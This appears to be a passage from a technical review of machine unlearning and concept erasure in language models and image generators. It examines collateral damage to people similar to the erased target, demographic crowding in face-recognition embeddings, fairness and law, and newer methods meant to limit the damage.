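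Different people's names can share words. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu and colleagues asked a model altered with NPO where the novelist Stephen King was born, and it replied that Stephen Hawking was born in Oxford. This shows how facts about someone with the same first name can replace the forgotten ones, though one reply cannot show whether the model's knowledge of Hawking had changed.

### Loss and distance

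In the same study, published in October 2026, Xu and colleagues plotted the loss on retained examples against their distance from the forgotten ones. They represented each example by the model's internal activations, h, and measured its distance from the average of the forgotten examples, μ:

distance = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

The matrix Σ describes how the forgotten examples vary around their average. If their standard deviation is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a retained example 4 units from the average has a distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 4 if it lies in the second. The matrix C in ROME's formula has a similar role.

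Retained examples closer to the forgotten ones lost more, as Dolgova and Stich's theory predicts, but the strength of the relation is unclear because Xu and colleagues report no correlation coefficient. They also don't say which model and data the plot comes from. Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and RWKU, a benchmark in which models must forget famous people.

Their measure of loss is also indirect. It measures how far an answer's wording has moved from the original model's, so a correct answer in new words counts as some loss. They preferred this distance to cosine similarity because it better distinguished forgotten examples from retained ones, but that does not prove it predicts damage better.

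The distances are useful in practice, though, because they hardly change during training. On part of RWKU, 95 per cent of retained examples moved by less than 2.8 per cent relative to the forgotten ones, and their order stayed almost the same. Engineers could therefore identify the examples most at risk before erasure begins. Xu and colleagues used the distances to give those examples more weight in training.

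### People connected with the target

RWKU covers 200 famous people. For each, it includes "neighbour" questions about closely related facts that are not solely about that person. Han and colleagues used 100 of these people, erasing each from a fresh copy of the model.

The table shows Llama 3 8B's average scores, which measure how much of the right answer appears in the reply. TriviaQA, a general quiz, tests more distant facts for comparison. CAE, Han and colleagues' own editing method, coordinates the changes to all the facts about a person. DPO trains the model to prefer some answers over others.

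| Method | Target | Neighbour questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 |
| Prompt only | 12.8 | 55.7 | 48.2 |

Under CAE, MEMIT and gradient ascent, the model lost 12 to 18 points on neighbour questions and less than 2 on general trivia. Its MMLU score stayed between 64.9 and 66.0 per cent under all three, so anyone checking only MMLU would have missed the damage. These results are good evidence that the damage was concentrated near the target.

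DPO, by contrast, removed 39 per cent of the neighbour score and 52 per cent of the trivia score, so much of its damage was general. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.1. NPO also removed a larger share of the trivia score than of the neighbour score in Llama 3, but not in Llama 3.1.

The method in the last row adds text to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, yet the neighbour score still fell by 35 points. In Llama 3.1 it fell from 79.7 to 19.4. The weights did not change, so overlapping weights cannot have caused the drop. The model probably avoided or garbled answers to anything that seemed connected with the target. Similar behaviour could account for some of the loss under the other methods, especially those that train the model to express ignorance. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would show how much.

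Han and colleagues also made one model forget five people in succession. They used the results to show that earlier erasures lasted, but the scores also show what happened to the model's knowledge of people it had not yet been made to forget. Each figure is the model's score on questions about one of the five, where 1 is perfect. The study identifies three of them only by first name.

| Forgotten so far | Bruce Lee | Jackie Chan | Warren | Christina |
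|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Stephen | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Stephen, Bruce Lee | – | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Stephen, Bruce Lee, Jackie Chan | – | – | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| All but Christina | – | – | – | 0.67 |

Forgetting Bruce Lee lowered the model's score on Jackie Chan, another martial arts star, by 0.22 and its scores on the others by at most 0.07, as expected if forgetting does more damage to similar people. But forgetting Chan then lowered its score on Warren by 0.50, for no obvious reason. The damage could have built up over several edits, although Christina's score hardly moved. Repeating the experiment in different orders would show whether the drop for Warren depends on forgetting Chan.

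### When neighbours are in the retain set

Choi and colleagues chose ten neighbours for each of their 20 targets. They looked for people whose Wikipedia pages and the target's page linked to each other, and picked the ten whose pages were most viewed. Some people were neighbours of several targets, so there were 144 different neighbours. The researchers included questions about these neighbours in the retain set used to train the model, then tested it on other questions about the same people.

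They compared two measures, averaged over five targets. Word overlap is the share of the reference answer that appears in the reply. The truth score asks whether the model still prefers a true statement to similar false ones:

truth score = 1 − (average probability of the false answers / probability of the true answer)

The score is zero if a typical false answer is more likely than the true one, and 50 per cent if it is half as likely. The "general" columns come from a test of ordinary instructions, and the retain set also contained examples of such instructions. Opt-Out, the paper's own method, is NPO plus a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values.

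| Llama 3.1 8B | Neighbours: overlap | Neighbours: truth | General: overlap | General: truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61.4 | 50.7 | 47.7 | 64.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.4 | 38.7 | 34.4 | 61.2 |
| NPO | 59.5 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 62.1 |
| Opt-Out | 62.0 | 40.0 | 35.9 | 62.0 |

The two measures show different losses. Measured by word overlap, answers about the neighbours were almost unharmed, while general answers lost 12 or 13 points. That loss may be partly due to style, because the questions about people had one-sentence answers, and a model trained to answer briefly will include fewer words from a long reference answer.

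On the truth score, answers about the neighbours fell by 9 to 12 points and general answers fell by about 3. A model can apparently keep giving the expected answer about a neighbour while becoming less able to distinguish it from a false one. The retain training may have contributed to the drop, because learning one sentence about a person can also make false sentences of the same form more likely. A control model given the same retain training, but nobody to forget, would settle whether it did.

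Leaving the neighbours out of the retain set made retention markedly worse but left forgetting about the same. The results in the table are therefore probably too optimistic for people outside the set. The same may be true for less famous people, because Choi and colleagues deliberately chose neighbours whose pages attract many readers.

### Linked people are not a demographic group

Two people's Wikipedia pages can be linked because they married, played for the same team or ran against each other in an election, even if they differ in sex, race and nationality. Millions of people who share all three with the person being forgotten have no link to that person. Bruce Lee and Jackie Chan share a profession, a film industry and an ethnic background, so we can't tell from the drop in Chan's score which of these mattered.

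None of these six studies reports its results by demographic group, so they don't show whether forgetting a person would cause unequal losses like those Halevy and colleagues found after some edits to citizenship.

Han and colleagues' procedure produces a separate altered model for each of 100 people, so it could be adapted to test whether the loss follows demographic similarity or shared facts. Researchers could ask each model about people who are linked to the target and people who are not, both from the target's group and from other groups. If the unaltered model answered questions about all four sets equally well, a greater loss for unlinked people from the target's group than for unlinked people from other groups would point to demographic similarity.

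## Who bears the damage, and when is it unfair?

Damage that follows similarity can still fall unequally on demographic groups. There are four ways for this to happen:

- Neighbours tend to belong to the target's own group, so a group with many targets also contains many of the people harmed.
- Members of some groups lie closer together in the embedding, which gives each target more neighbours.
- A model may already handle one group poorly, so that more of its members are close to failing.
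- People in some groups may ask for erasure more often.

The effects multiply. Suppose every neighbour belongs to the target's group and no two targets share a neighbour. The share of a group that loses recognition is then

targets per member × neighbours per target × chance that a neighbour fails

If a group has one target per 1,000 members, and each target has five neighbours with a 10 per cent chance of failure, the group loses recognition for 0.05 per cent of its members. A group with twice as many targets, three times as many neighbours per target and twice the chance of failure loses recognition for 0.6 per cent, or 12 times as much.

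### How crowded are face embeddings?

False-match tests give the best evidence on crowding. If a recogniser often confuses people within a group, many members of that group lie close together in the embedding.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognisers that developers submit. It measures false matches by comparing two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, according to its *FRTE Demographics*. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, which NIST updated in December 2025, charts one algorithm's results for 60 combinations of country, age and sex. The threshold should have let through about 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons, but the actual rate depended heavily on the group.

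| Group | False match rate | Expected look-alikes among 10,000 people in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 | 139 |

The last column multiplies each rate by 10,000. If the model also stopped recognising everyone that close to a target, erasing one of the Nigerian women would affect more than a hundred others, while erasing one of the Polish men would affect fewer than one on average. These rates come from unaltered recognisers, so they measure how many people are exposed, not how many an erasure would harm. Huang and colleagues found that facts in denser regions of GPT-J changed more often after edits, but a face recogniser may behave differently.

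The closest look-alikes probably share the target's group, since false matches were far rarer between groups than within them. But NIST chose groups from widely separated regions, so the difference may be smaller in a mixed population.

When a system searches a whole gallery, the number of people from each group also affects how often it returns false hits. In one of NIST's examples, searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery returned a false hit about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, and adjusting for this reduces the difference to about 60-fold per comparison. For West African women, of whom the gallery held only 10,675, the same adjustment raises the difference from 19-fold per search to about 50-fold per comparison.

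Crowding also depends on the algorithm. In another NIST example, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. NIST attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity, but says that a group's scores can also rise because the training data contained too few of its members. More varied training data might therefore reduce crowding.

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) shows that the face recogniser ArcFace tended to score two different women as more similar than two different men, among Caucasian, African American and Asian people alike. It also tended to score two photographs of the same woman as less similar than two photographs of the same man. Women therefore had more near neighbours, and their correct matches exceeded the threshold by a smaller margin.

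Crowding and a weak baseline do not always go together. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) measures how well a recogniser separates genuine pairs (G) from false ones (I, for "impostor"), using their average scores μ and standard deviations σ:

d′ = |μ_G − μ_I| / √[(σ_G² + σ_I²) / 2]

African-American men had the largest d′, followed by Caucasian men, African-American women and Caucasian women. But operators normally use one threshold for all groups, so two groups with the same d′ can have very different error rates. Suppose genuine pairs average 0.65 and false pairs 0.05 in one group, against 0.75 and 0.15 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.08 throughout. Both groups have a d′ of 7.5. At a threshold of 0.40, the higher-scoring group has nearly 150 times as many false matches, but the recogniser rejects its genuine pairs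 nearly 150 times less often. Its members have more look-alikes, but their genuine scores can also fall further before they drop below the threshold.

NIST finds that groups generally differ much more in false matches than in missed matches. In leading face recognition systems, crowding may therefore cause more inequality than a weak baseline does.

*Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) notes that slightly more false matches between pairs can become appreciably more false hits in a large gallery. UK police search more than 19 million custody photographs for suspects' faces. When the National Physical Laboratory tested their algorithm at one of the lower settings, the rate of false hits was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The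 figure for Black people combines 0.4 per cent for men with 9.9 per cent for women, so a breakdown by race alone would have hidden how much higher the rate was for Black women. The make-up of the gallery may account for part of these differences.

### Who asks to be forgotten?

There is little evidence on which groups make more requests. De Min and colleagues cite a study of removal requests to news websites, which found that 44.4 per cent of the requests concerned professional wrongdoing or crime. That figure describes the content people wanted removed, not their race, sex or age.

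They also cite *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* as finding that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to ask to be forgotten. That paper took the claim from earlier work and did not test it.

Developers sometimes choose whom a model should forget, rather than responding to requests. If a developer makes an image generator forget celebrities to prevent fake pictures of them, the groups most exposed to collateral damage will be those with many famous members.

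### How an average hides the loss

Suppose a model recognises each of 1,000 retained people 95 per cent of the time. An erasure lowers this to 60 per cent for 20 neighbours and leaves the rest unharmed. If 15 of the neighbours belong to a group of 100, the losses are:

| People | Number | Before | After | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone retained | 1,000 | 95% | 94.3% | 0.7 |
| The group | 100 | 95% | 89.75% | 5.25 |
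| Everyone else | 900 | 95% | 94.81% | 0.19 |
| The neighbours | 20 | 95% | 60% | 35 |

The group loses 27 times as much as everyone else, even though the overall loss looks negligible. The group's average also understates the loss to the 15 people affected, because it includes 85 who lost nothing.

Reporting results by group would not necessarily reveal the problem. If researchers tested each member of the group on one photograph before the erasure and a different one afterwards, the standard error of the change would be about 3.7 points, so a true loss of 5.25 points could easily be mistaken for chance. Using the same photographs both times is more sensitive. About five people would go from recognised to unrecognised, and none would go the other way. But if changes in both directions were equally likely, all five changes would go the same way by chance one time in 16. Researchers therefore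 need to repeat the test with many targets.

### What a sound test would need

A test for collateral damage should use at least the scores from before and after the erasure, and ideally a control model that goes through the same procedure without erasing anybody. It should compare neighbours with non-neighbours who had the same baseline scores, since people near the threshold fail more easily.

Matching neighbours with non-neighbours on baseline scores can overstate the damage to neighbours. If neighbours generally score lower, those who match a high-scoring non-neighbour will include some who did well on the first test by chance. Their scores would tend to fall on a second test even if the model had not changed. Researchers can avoid this by matching people on one set of photographs and measuring the change on another.

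Studies should report results for combinations such as Black women, not just for race and sex separately. They should also erase several targets from each group, because with only one, the effect of an unusual face could be mistaken for a group difference. Erasing targets from every group and measuring the effect on every group would also show whether the damage stays within the target's own group or falls on the same group whoever the target is.

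Finally, researchers need to know how often their evaluator is wrong about each group. Suppose a face recogniser judges whether generated portraits show the right person. If its error rates stay constant,

measured loss = true loss × (share of right portraits it accepts − share of wrong portraits it accepts)

Suppose the share of correct portraits falls by 10 points for each of two groups. If the recogniser accepts 95 per cent of correct portraits and 1 per cent of wrong ones for the first group, the measured loss is 9.4 points. If it accepts 85 per cent of correct portraits and 15 per cent of wrong ones for the second, the measured loss is only 7. An evaluator that confuses members of a crowded group will therefore understate that group's losses. Erasure may also change the evaluator's error rates. Wei and colleagues found that their object classifier agreed with people less often about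 pictures from altered generators.

Each of the main experiments has only part of this design. Halevy and colleagues reported results by group, but each group faced different edits. Haruna and colleagues also reported results by group, but for only one target. Wei and colleagues and Öztürk and colleagues used many targets but did not break down the losses by group. None of the four can show whether look-alikes in one group lose more than equally close look-alikes in another.

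### Losing data is a different problem

Research on fairness in unlearning has mostly concerned people who withdraw their records from the training data. Many of the experiments involve SISA, a method described in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that reduces the computation needed for retraining. Engineers split the training data into shards, train a separate model on each shard, and combine the models' predictions by vote. When somebody withdraws a record, they retrain only the model trained on it. Accuracy falls as the number of shards or requests grows.

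*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* compared SISA with full retraining and with AmnesiacML, which undoes the weight changes from the training batches that contained the deleted records. It used three tabular datasets, for predicting income, whether bank customers would open a deposit account, and whether defendants would reoffend. Deleting 1 to 20 per cent of the records at random had no clear effect on fairness.

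The researchers then deleted half of one group's records. In nine of ten comparisons, SISA came closest to giving both groups favourable predictions at the same rate, provided the people likely to request deletion were all in the same shards, which would require an operator to predict who would ask. Full retraining changed fairness only slightly, whereas De Min and colleagues found large losses after retraining without most photographs of one group, possibly because they deleted people who shared both a demographic attribute and a correct answer, such as being male and blond. Deleting half the women from a table of incomes still leaves many women with high incomes and many with low ones.

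Koch and Soll (2023) concluded in *No Matter How You Slice It* that SISA harms minority classes. A class here is a category that the model predicts, not necessarily a demographic group. The harm could arise because each model sees few examples of a rare class. If 100 examples are split across 21 shards, each model learns from about five. Voting can then make the problem worse. With two possible answers and independent errors, if 21 models are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right only 17 per cent of the time. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 83 per cent of the time.

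Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, tried to combine deletion with a fairness penalty during training. The penalty compares people from different groups who have the same correct answer, and it grows if the model tends to score one group higher. Most fast unlearning methods assume that each record contributes separately to the training objective. The penalty breaks this assumption because it compares each person's record with many others. Oesterling and colleagues derived an update that accounts for these comparisons and runs 2 to 20 times faster than retraining.

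They tested it on logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, with race as the group. They measured unfairness by averaging two gaps between groups, in the rate of correct positive predictions and in the rate of false positives. If those rates are 80 and 10 per cent for one group and 70 and 14 per cent for another, the gaps are 10 and 4 points and the score is 7. The method closely matched a model retrained with the same penalty and was generally fairer than methods without a penalty, whether the deletions came from the minority or the majority.

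The method guarantees only that the result stays close to the retrained model, which may itself be unfair when few of a group's records remain. In one dataset, the minority made up only 10 per cent of the records. Deleting that many minority records removed the whole group, and the model's performance fell drastically.

Oesterling and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which deletions make a model worse for one group, which prompts more people in that group to ask for deletion. They did not test whether people behave this way.

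In all these experiments, the harm comes from what the model can no longer learn. By contrast, erasing one person's representation can harm others whose photographs are still in the training data or were never in it. Öztürk and colleagues erased people who had not been in the training data either, so withdrawn records cannot explain the losses among others outside it.

*Representation Invariance and Allocation* (2025) proposes that the separation between groups in a partly retrained model's embedding determines how much the model depends on data from a group. It notes that a model sometimes performs just as well on a group that is absent from its training data. This is probably because the model can learn about that group from a similar one. Similarity would then protect a group that has lost its data, but expose it to damage when engineers edit the model to forget somebody from the other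 group.

The remedies differ too. Engineers can make up for lost data by collecting more photographs or counting the remaining ones more heavily, but neither would undo an edit to the model's weights unless they also trained the model again on those photographs.

### When is unequal damage unfair?

A loss of accuracy is not always a loss to the person whom the model fails to recognise. NIST's examples show how much depends on the use:

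| Use | The system misses the right person | The system matches the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a building | The user has to try again or prove their identity another way | An outsider may get in |
| Boarding an aircraft | Airline staff check the passenger's documents | A stowaway may get on |
| Watch list at a stadium | Somebody on the list goes unnoticed | Staff may act against a bystander |

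If an erasure makes a model fail to recognise more women, it burdens women who use their faces to unlock an account and helps women who are on a watch list. A missed watch-list match harms the people the list was supposed to protect.

The advantage to people on a watch list may not last. An operator who gets fewer matches has a reason to lower the threshold, which produces more false matches, especially in crowded groups. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied for a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Similarly, an erasure that makes people harder to match could eventually lead to more false accusations against their look-alikes.

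Where recognition is useful, the neighbours have a strong complaint. They did not ask for the erasure, may not know that it happened, and cannot avoid it, because they were affected only for resembling somebody. Users of a building's entry system can use a card or a code if the operator provides one, but a person about whom a language model has begun to state false facts has no such alternative.

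Operators should not refuse requests just because they might harm neighbours. People in crowded groups have the most look-alikes, so they would be refused most often, and unequal privacy would replace unequal accuracy. A Nigerian woman over 65, for example, would have a weaker right to be forgotten than a young Polish man because of how a recogniser represents her face.

It is fairer to put the burden on the operator, who chooses the method and can test it, than on the person making the request, who can do neither. An operator who could have avoided harming similar people with reasonable effort, or who never checked whether they were harmed, has little defence. If every available method does some damage, the operator can still offer the people affected another way to identify themselves.

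Equal losses can still be unfair. If one group starts at 95 per cent accuracy and another at 80, taking 5 points from each adds to the burden on people who were already worse off. Haruna and colleagues' results show the opposite risk, since one of their methods narrowed the gap between retained groups by making the classifier worse for men. A fair assessment has to consider each group's final accuracy as well as its loss, and should not count harm to the better-served group as progress.

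### What the law settles

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the data are no longer necessary or the person withdraws consent. The exceptions include freedom of expression, legal obligations and some kinds of research. Article 17 has no general exception for cases where erasure would make a system less accurate for other people.

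The law also does not prescribe a technical method. An organisation that holds someone's photograph and face embedding in a gallery can delete both without changing the recogniser, so look-alikes are not harmed. It is much less clear when the law requires a change to a trained model. The answer depends partly on whether the model contains the person's data. That is easier to argue for a language model that outputs the person's biography than for a recogniser that was not trained on images of them.

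Neighbours also have rights under the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to process them fairly. A language model that starts giving a false birthplace for a retained person clearly raises a question of accuracy. A failed face match is harder to treat as an accuracy problem, because the person's stored photograph may be accurate.

Equality law deals more directly with harm to groups. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a practice that applies to everyone can be unlawful if it puts people of one race or sex at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Honouring a request for erasure is plausibly a legitimate aim, so a dispute would probably be about whether a less damaging method was available. The Act sets no minimum size for the disadvantage. A 5-point loss of accuracy might matter greatly when checking identities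 at a border but hardly at all when sorting a photo album.

Public bodies in Britain must also consider how their practices affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The case did not concern erasure, but the same reasoning would seem to apply to a police force that altered its software without retesting it for bias.

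These duties are hard to enforce if nobody reports test results. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had learned of the bias in the police algorithm only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Damage from an erasure would be even harder to notice, because an outsider would need test results from both the old model and the new one.

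### Blocking a name

In 2024, a filter stopped ChatGPT from writing "David Mayer". It matched the name and didn't use embeddings, so it affected everyone called David Mayer, however little they resembled the intended person. It didn't affect people with other names, even if they looked like him or had the same career.

The harm from a name filter is easier to predict than the harm from altering a model, because an operator can use a population register to estimate how many people a block would affect, and which groups most, before applying it. The block on "David Mayer" was also easy to notice and reverse. An altered model gives no sign when it is wrong about a similar person, and to undo the damage the operator may have to restore a saved copy of the old weights, which also restores what the model knew about the target.

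## Can a model forget one thing and spare its neighbours?

Newer methods can make an image generator forget 50 celebrities while lowering recognition of other celebrities by only 2 or 3 points on average. Protection is less certain for people outside the retain set, and none of the methods below limits the loss for any demographic group.

### Which neighbours should go too?

An image generator made to forget Beyoncé should presumably also stop responding to "Queen Bey", since the nickname refers to her, but it should still draw Whitney Houston, a different person who looks similar. Similarity scores don't reliably distinguish nicknames from look-alikes.

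Liu, An and colleagues (2024) deliberately erase associated concepts in *RealEra*. They found that a generator altered to forget Tom Cruise could draw him anyway when asked for a still from "Mission Impossible". Their method adds random noise to the target's embedding and redirects the resulting nearby points to the anchor. It also trains the model to leave some points further away unchanged.

They tested each part by erasing "automobile", one of ten object classes. The table gives the percentage of pictures that CLIP recognised as the class in question.

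| Version | Automobile | Synonyms | Nine other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 3.4 | 22.2 | 98.9 |
| With nearby points erased | 1.9 | 3.2 | 88.2 |
| With further points also protected | 1.9 | 4.8 | 97.5 |

Erasing the nearby points nearly eliminated the synonyms but lowered the other classes' scores by 10.7 points on average. Trucks were one of those classes, and the average would be the same if the generator had lost 96 points on trucks and none on the rest. Protecting points further out recovered most of the loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as an associated concept or how to control the scope of an erasure.

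Random points near the target in embedding space are a poor guide to which concepts share its meaning. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, measured CLIP similarities to "dog". "Cat" scored 0.91 and "pig" 0.89, but "service dog" scored 0.86 and "hound" 0.84. Any region around "dog" wide enough to include "hound" would also include "cat", "pig", "wolf", "fox", "dingo" and "goat".

They therefore asked ChatGPT to list, for each target, 15 descriptions to erase and 15 similar concepts to keep. ChatGPT also rated its confidence in each entry, and that rating sets the entry's weight in training. The training adds both lists to ESD, the method that steers a generator away from the target. The researchers held back five entries from each list to test whether the lists generalised.

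The table shows how often another AI model said that a picture showed the intended celebrity, in per cent.

| Method | Erased celebrity | Held-back descriptions | Listed people to keep | Held-back people to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.9 | 17.9 | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| ESD | 1.8 | 10.8 | 72.9 | 68.4 |
| RealEra | 12.7 | 11.5 | 82.2 | 85.4 |
| CRCE | 1.8 | 1.3 | 87.4 | 87.0 |

The comparison with ESD is the most informative, because CRCE builds on it. The two erased the target equally well, but CRCE kept 19 points more of the held-back people. The comparison with RealEra is weaker, because Xue and colleagues rebuilt it without access to its code. Some of the other baselines also look doubtful. UCE kept only 5 per cent of the held-back celebrities in Xue and colleagues' test, but more than 80 per cent of similar celebrities in a test by Wei and colleagues. That gap is very large,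 even for tests that used different prompts and evaluators.

The lists themselves can cause damage. The descriptions to erase for Tom Cruise include "dramatic roles veteran", which fits hundreds of actors, and "Nicole Kidman's Former Spouse", although ChatGPT was told not to mention other people. Kidman is not on the list of people to keep, which consists of 15 male actors. Xue and colleagues report one such failure, in which erasing the Joker through the description "Gotham City antagonist" also damaged Batman because the generator strongly associates Batman with Gotham City.

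### Removing less of what faces have in common

Even an edit with the right scope can remove features that the target shares with everyone else. AdaVD has this problem because it subtracts the target's whole direction. CARE, by Upman and colleagues, uses a few retained examples to correct the direction before subtracting it.

Let t be the target's value and b₁ to b_M the values of M retained examples (six in the main version). CARE first computes a matrix that records which directions the retained examples use heavily:

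Σ = (b₁b₁ᵀ + … + b_Mb_Mᵀ) / M + γI

Here I is the identity matrix and γ is the shrinkage parameter. The corrected direction is

d = Σ⁻¹t

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the parts of t that the retained examples use heavily, so d points mostly towards what is distinctive about the target. CARE then changes each value v in the prompt to

v′ = v − gate × [(d·v) / (d·d)] d

The gate is close to zero for values unlike the target's, so the edit mainly affects the target and its neighbours.

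Suppose each value has just two numbers, the first for what all faces share and the second for the target's identity. The target is (0.8, 0.6), and the retained examples are all (1, 0). With the gate fully open, the edit has these effects:

| γ | Retained face (1, 0) becomes | Target (0.8, 0.6) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (same as AdaVD) | (0.36, −0.48) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.69, −0.46) | (0.28, −0.18) |
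| 0.2 | (0.95, −0.21) | (0.64, −0.14) |
| Close to 0 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0) |

AdaVD removes the target completely but also removes most of the general facial features from the retained face. A small γ removes mainly the identity and leaves these shared features almost intact.

Upman and colleagues prove that, as γ approaches zero, any value that is a weighted sum of the retained examples stays the same. A look-alike may not be such a sum. In the example, one at (0.9, 0.4) would end up at (0.9, 0), losing the part it shares with the target but not with the retained examples.

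In practice, erasure sets in abruptly as γ rises. The researchers erased Bruce Lee and used the CLIP score to measure how well the pictures still matched his name. The score was about 31 in the unaltered model and 30 at a γ of 0.05 or 0.10, so the method had hardly erased him at those settings. At 0.20 the score fell to 17.2. Raising γ further to 1 did not improve the erasure, but it did more damage to pictures of Tom Cruise.

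### CARE's results for celebrities

The main measure of damage is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures. It is zero if the erasure changes nothing, so lower is better. The table gives the results after erasing Bruce Lee.

| Retained person | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Cruise | 13.11 | 5.89 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 6.68 | 3.29 |
| Anne Hathaway | 6.39 | 5.07 |
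| Melania Trump | 5.08 | 4.37 |

CARE also erased Lee more thoroughly, with a CLIP score of 18.4 against 20.7 for AdaVD. Upman and colleagues copied the AdaVD figures from earlier work, but they also ran both methods themselves in a smaller test and found a similar gap for Cruise, 11.72 against 6.53.

The results for cartoon characters are less clear because the two measures conflict. After the generator forgot Snoopy, SpongeBob's FID was better under CARE than under AdaVD, but his CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7 under CARE and hardly changed under AdaVD. The researchers treat the CLIP scores of retained characters as secondary and do not explain the drop.

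Tom Cruise was the only other man in the Bruce Lee test, and he fared worst. The next table sorts CARE's FID scores by sex for all three erased celebrities, to check whether people of the target's sex generally fare worse.

| Erased | Retained, same sex | Retained, other sex |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | Cruise 5.89 | Monroe 3.29, Trump 4.37, Hathaway 5.07 |
| Marilyn Monroe | Trump 4.36, Hathaway 5.01 | Lee 5.92, Cruise 4.53 |
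| Melania Trump | Monroe 4.06, Hathaway 6.85 | Lee 6.33, Cruise 4.38 |

There is no consistent pattern. After Monroe was erased, the men averaged 5.2 and the women 4.7. After Trump was erased, the averages were almost equal. AdaVD's scores also show a clear same-sex loss only for Bruce Lee.

Five celebrities are too few to settle the question. Lee's pictures changed more than Cruise's no matter which woman the method erased, so some people's pictures may change more easily than others'. FID is also affected by changes in clothing or background, and it does not measure whether the face still belongs to the right person.

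### A gate that opens only for the target

CARE's gate evaluates each word's value separately. Concept Pinpoint Eraser, a method by Lee and colleagues, uses a gate that depends on the whole prompt, so it can open for "Bill Clinton" and stay shut for "Bill Murray".

By the theorem described earlier, a strong edit to cross-attention disturbs all retained concepts to some extent. The gate is designed to address this problem. Such an edit applies the same linear transformation to every prompt, so a small retain set cannot cancel the disturbance for celebrities, paintings and cartoon characters at once.

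Concept Pinpoint Eraser multiplies the edit by a factor that depends on the prompt:

change = edit × embedding × gate

If the gate were exactly zero for every retained concept, only the target would change. Lee and colleagues say a perfect gate is not feasible, so they train an approximate one. A language model supplies a pool of concepts similar to the target, and the training penalises any change to the few most similar. It also mixes pairs of these concepts and adds noise, to keep the gate from just memorising the list. Training alternates with a search for altered embeddings that bring the target back, and the gate learns to block those too.

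The researchers erased 50 celebrities and removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The first two columns give the percentage of pictures in which a detector recognised the right celebrity, and the last gives the CLIP score for retained artists' styles.

| Version | Erased celebrities | Retained celebrities | Retained styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.4 | 90.9 | 29.0 |
| Full method | 0.4 | 88.3 | 29.0 |
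| Without the gate | 9.8 | 84.0 | 25.6 |
| Without the penalty on similar concepts | 0.1 | 72.5 | 28.1 |

Removing the gate harmed the artists' styles most, as the theorem would suggest for concepts far from the target, while removing the penalty mainly harmed other celebrities. A gate alone is therefore not enough to protect close neighbours, probably because their prompts are similar enough to the target's to open it.

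### Training hardest on the nearest examples

To protect what a language model should keep, Xu and colleagues give it more practice on the retained examples closest to the forgotten ones. Their adaptive neighbourhood sampling ranks the N retained examples from nearest to furthest before training starts and gives each a weight:

weight = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − rank / (αN))

Training then draws examples in proportion to their weights. For instance, with 1,000 examples, α = 0.2 and β = 4, the nearest example has a weight of almost 5, the hundredth has a weight of 3, and every example after the two-hundredth has a weight of 1.

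One test used questions about famous people and two versions of a method that rewards the model for withholding the facts it is meant to forget. The scores measure how much of the right answer appears in the model's reply.

| Training version | Neighbour questions, equal weights | Neighbour questions, adaptive sampling | Forgotten facts, equal weights | Forgotten facts, adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
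| PPO | 61.6 | 67.7 | 24.0 | 23.7 |
| GRPO | 65.3 | 71.1 | 22.1 | 22.6 |

The unaltered model scored 87.6 on the neighbour questions, so the sampling recovered about a quarter of the loss. Forgetting barely changed on average, but the model revealed more forgotten facts when questions were designed to trick it into doing so. Its score on those questions rose from 26.8 to 32.5 under PPO and from 31.5 to 34.0 under GRPO. Giving the same extra weight to randomly chosen examples would show how much of the benefit depends on choosing the nearest ones.

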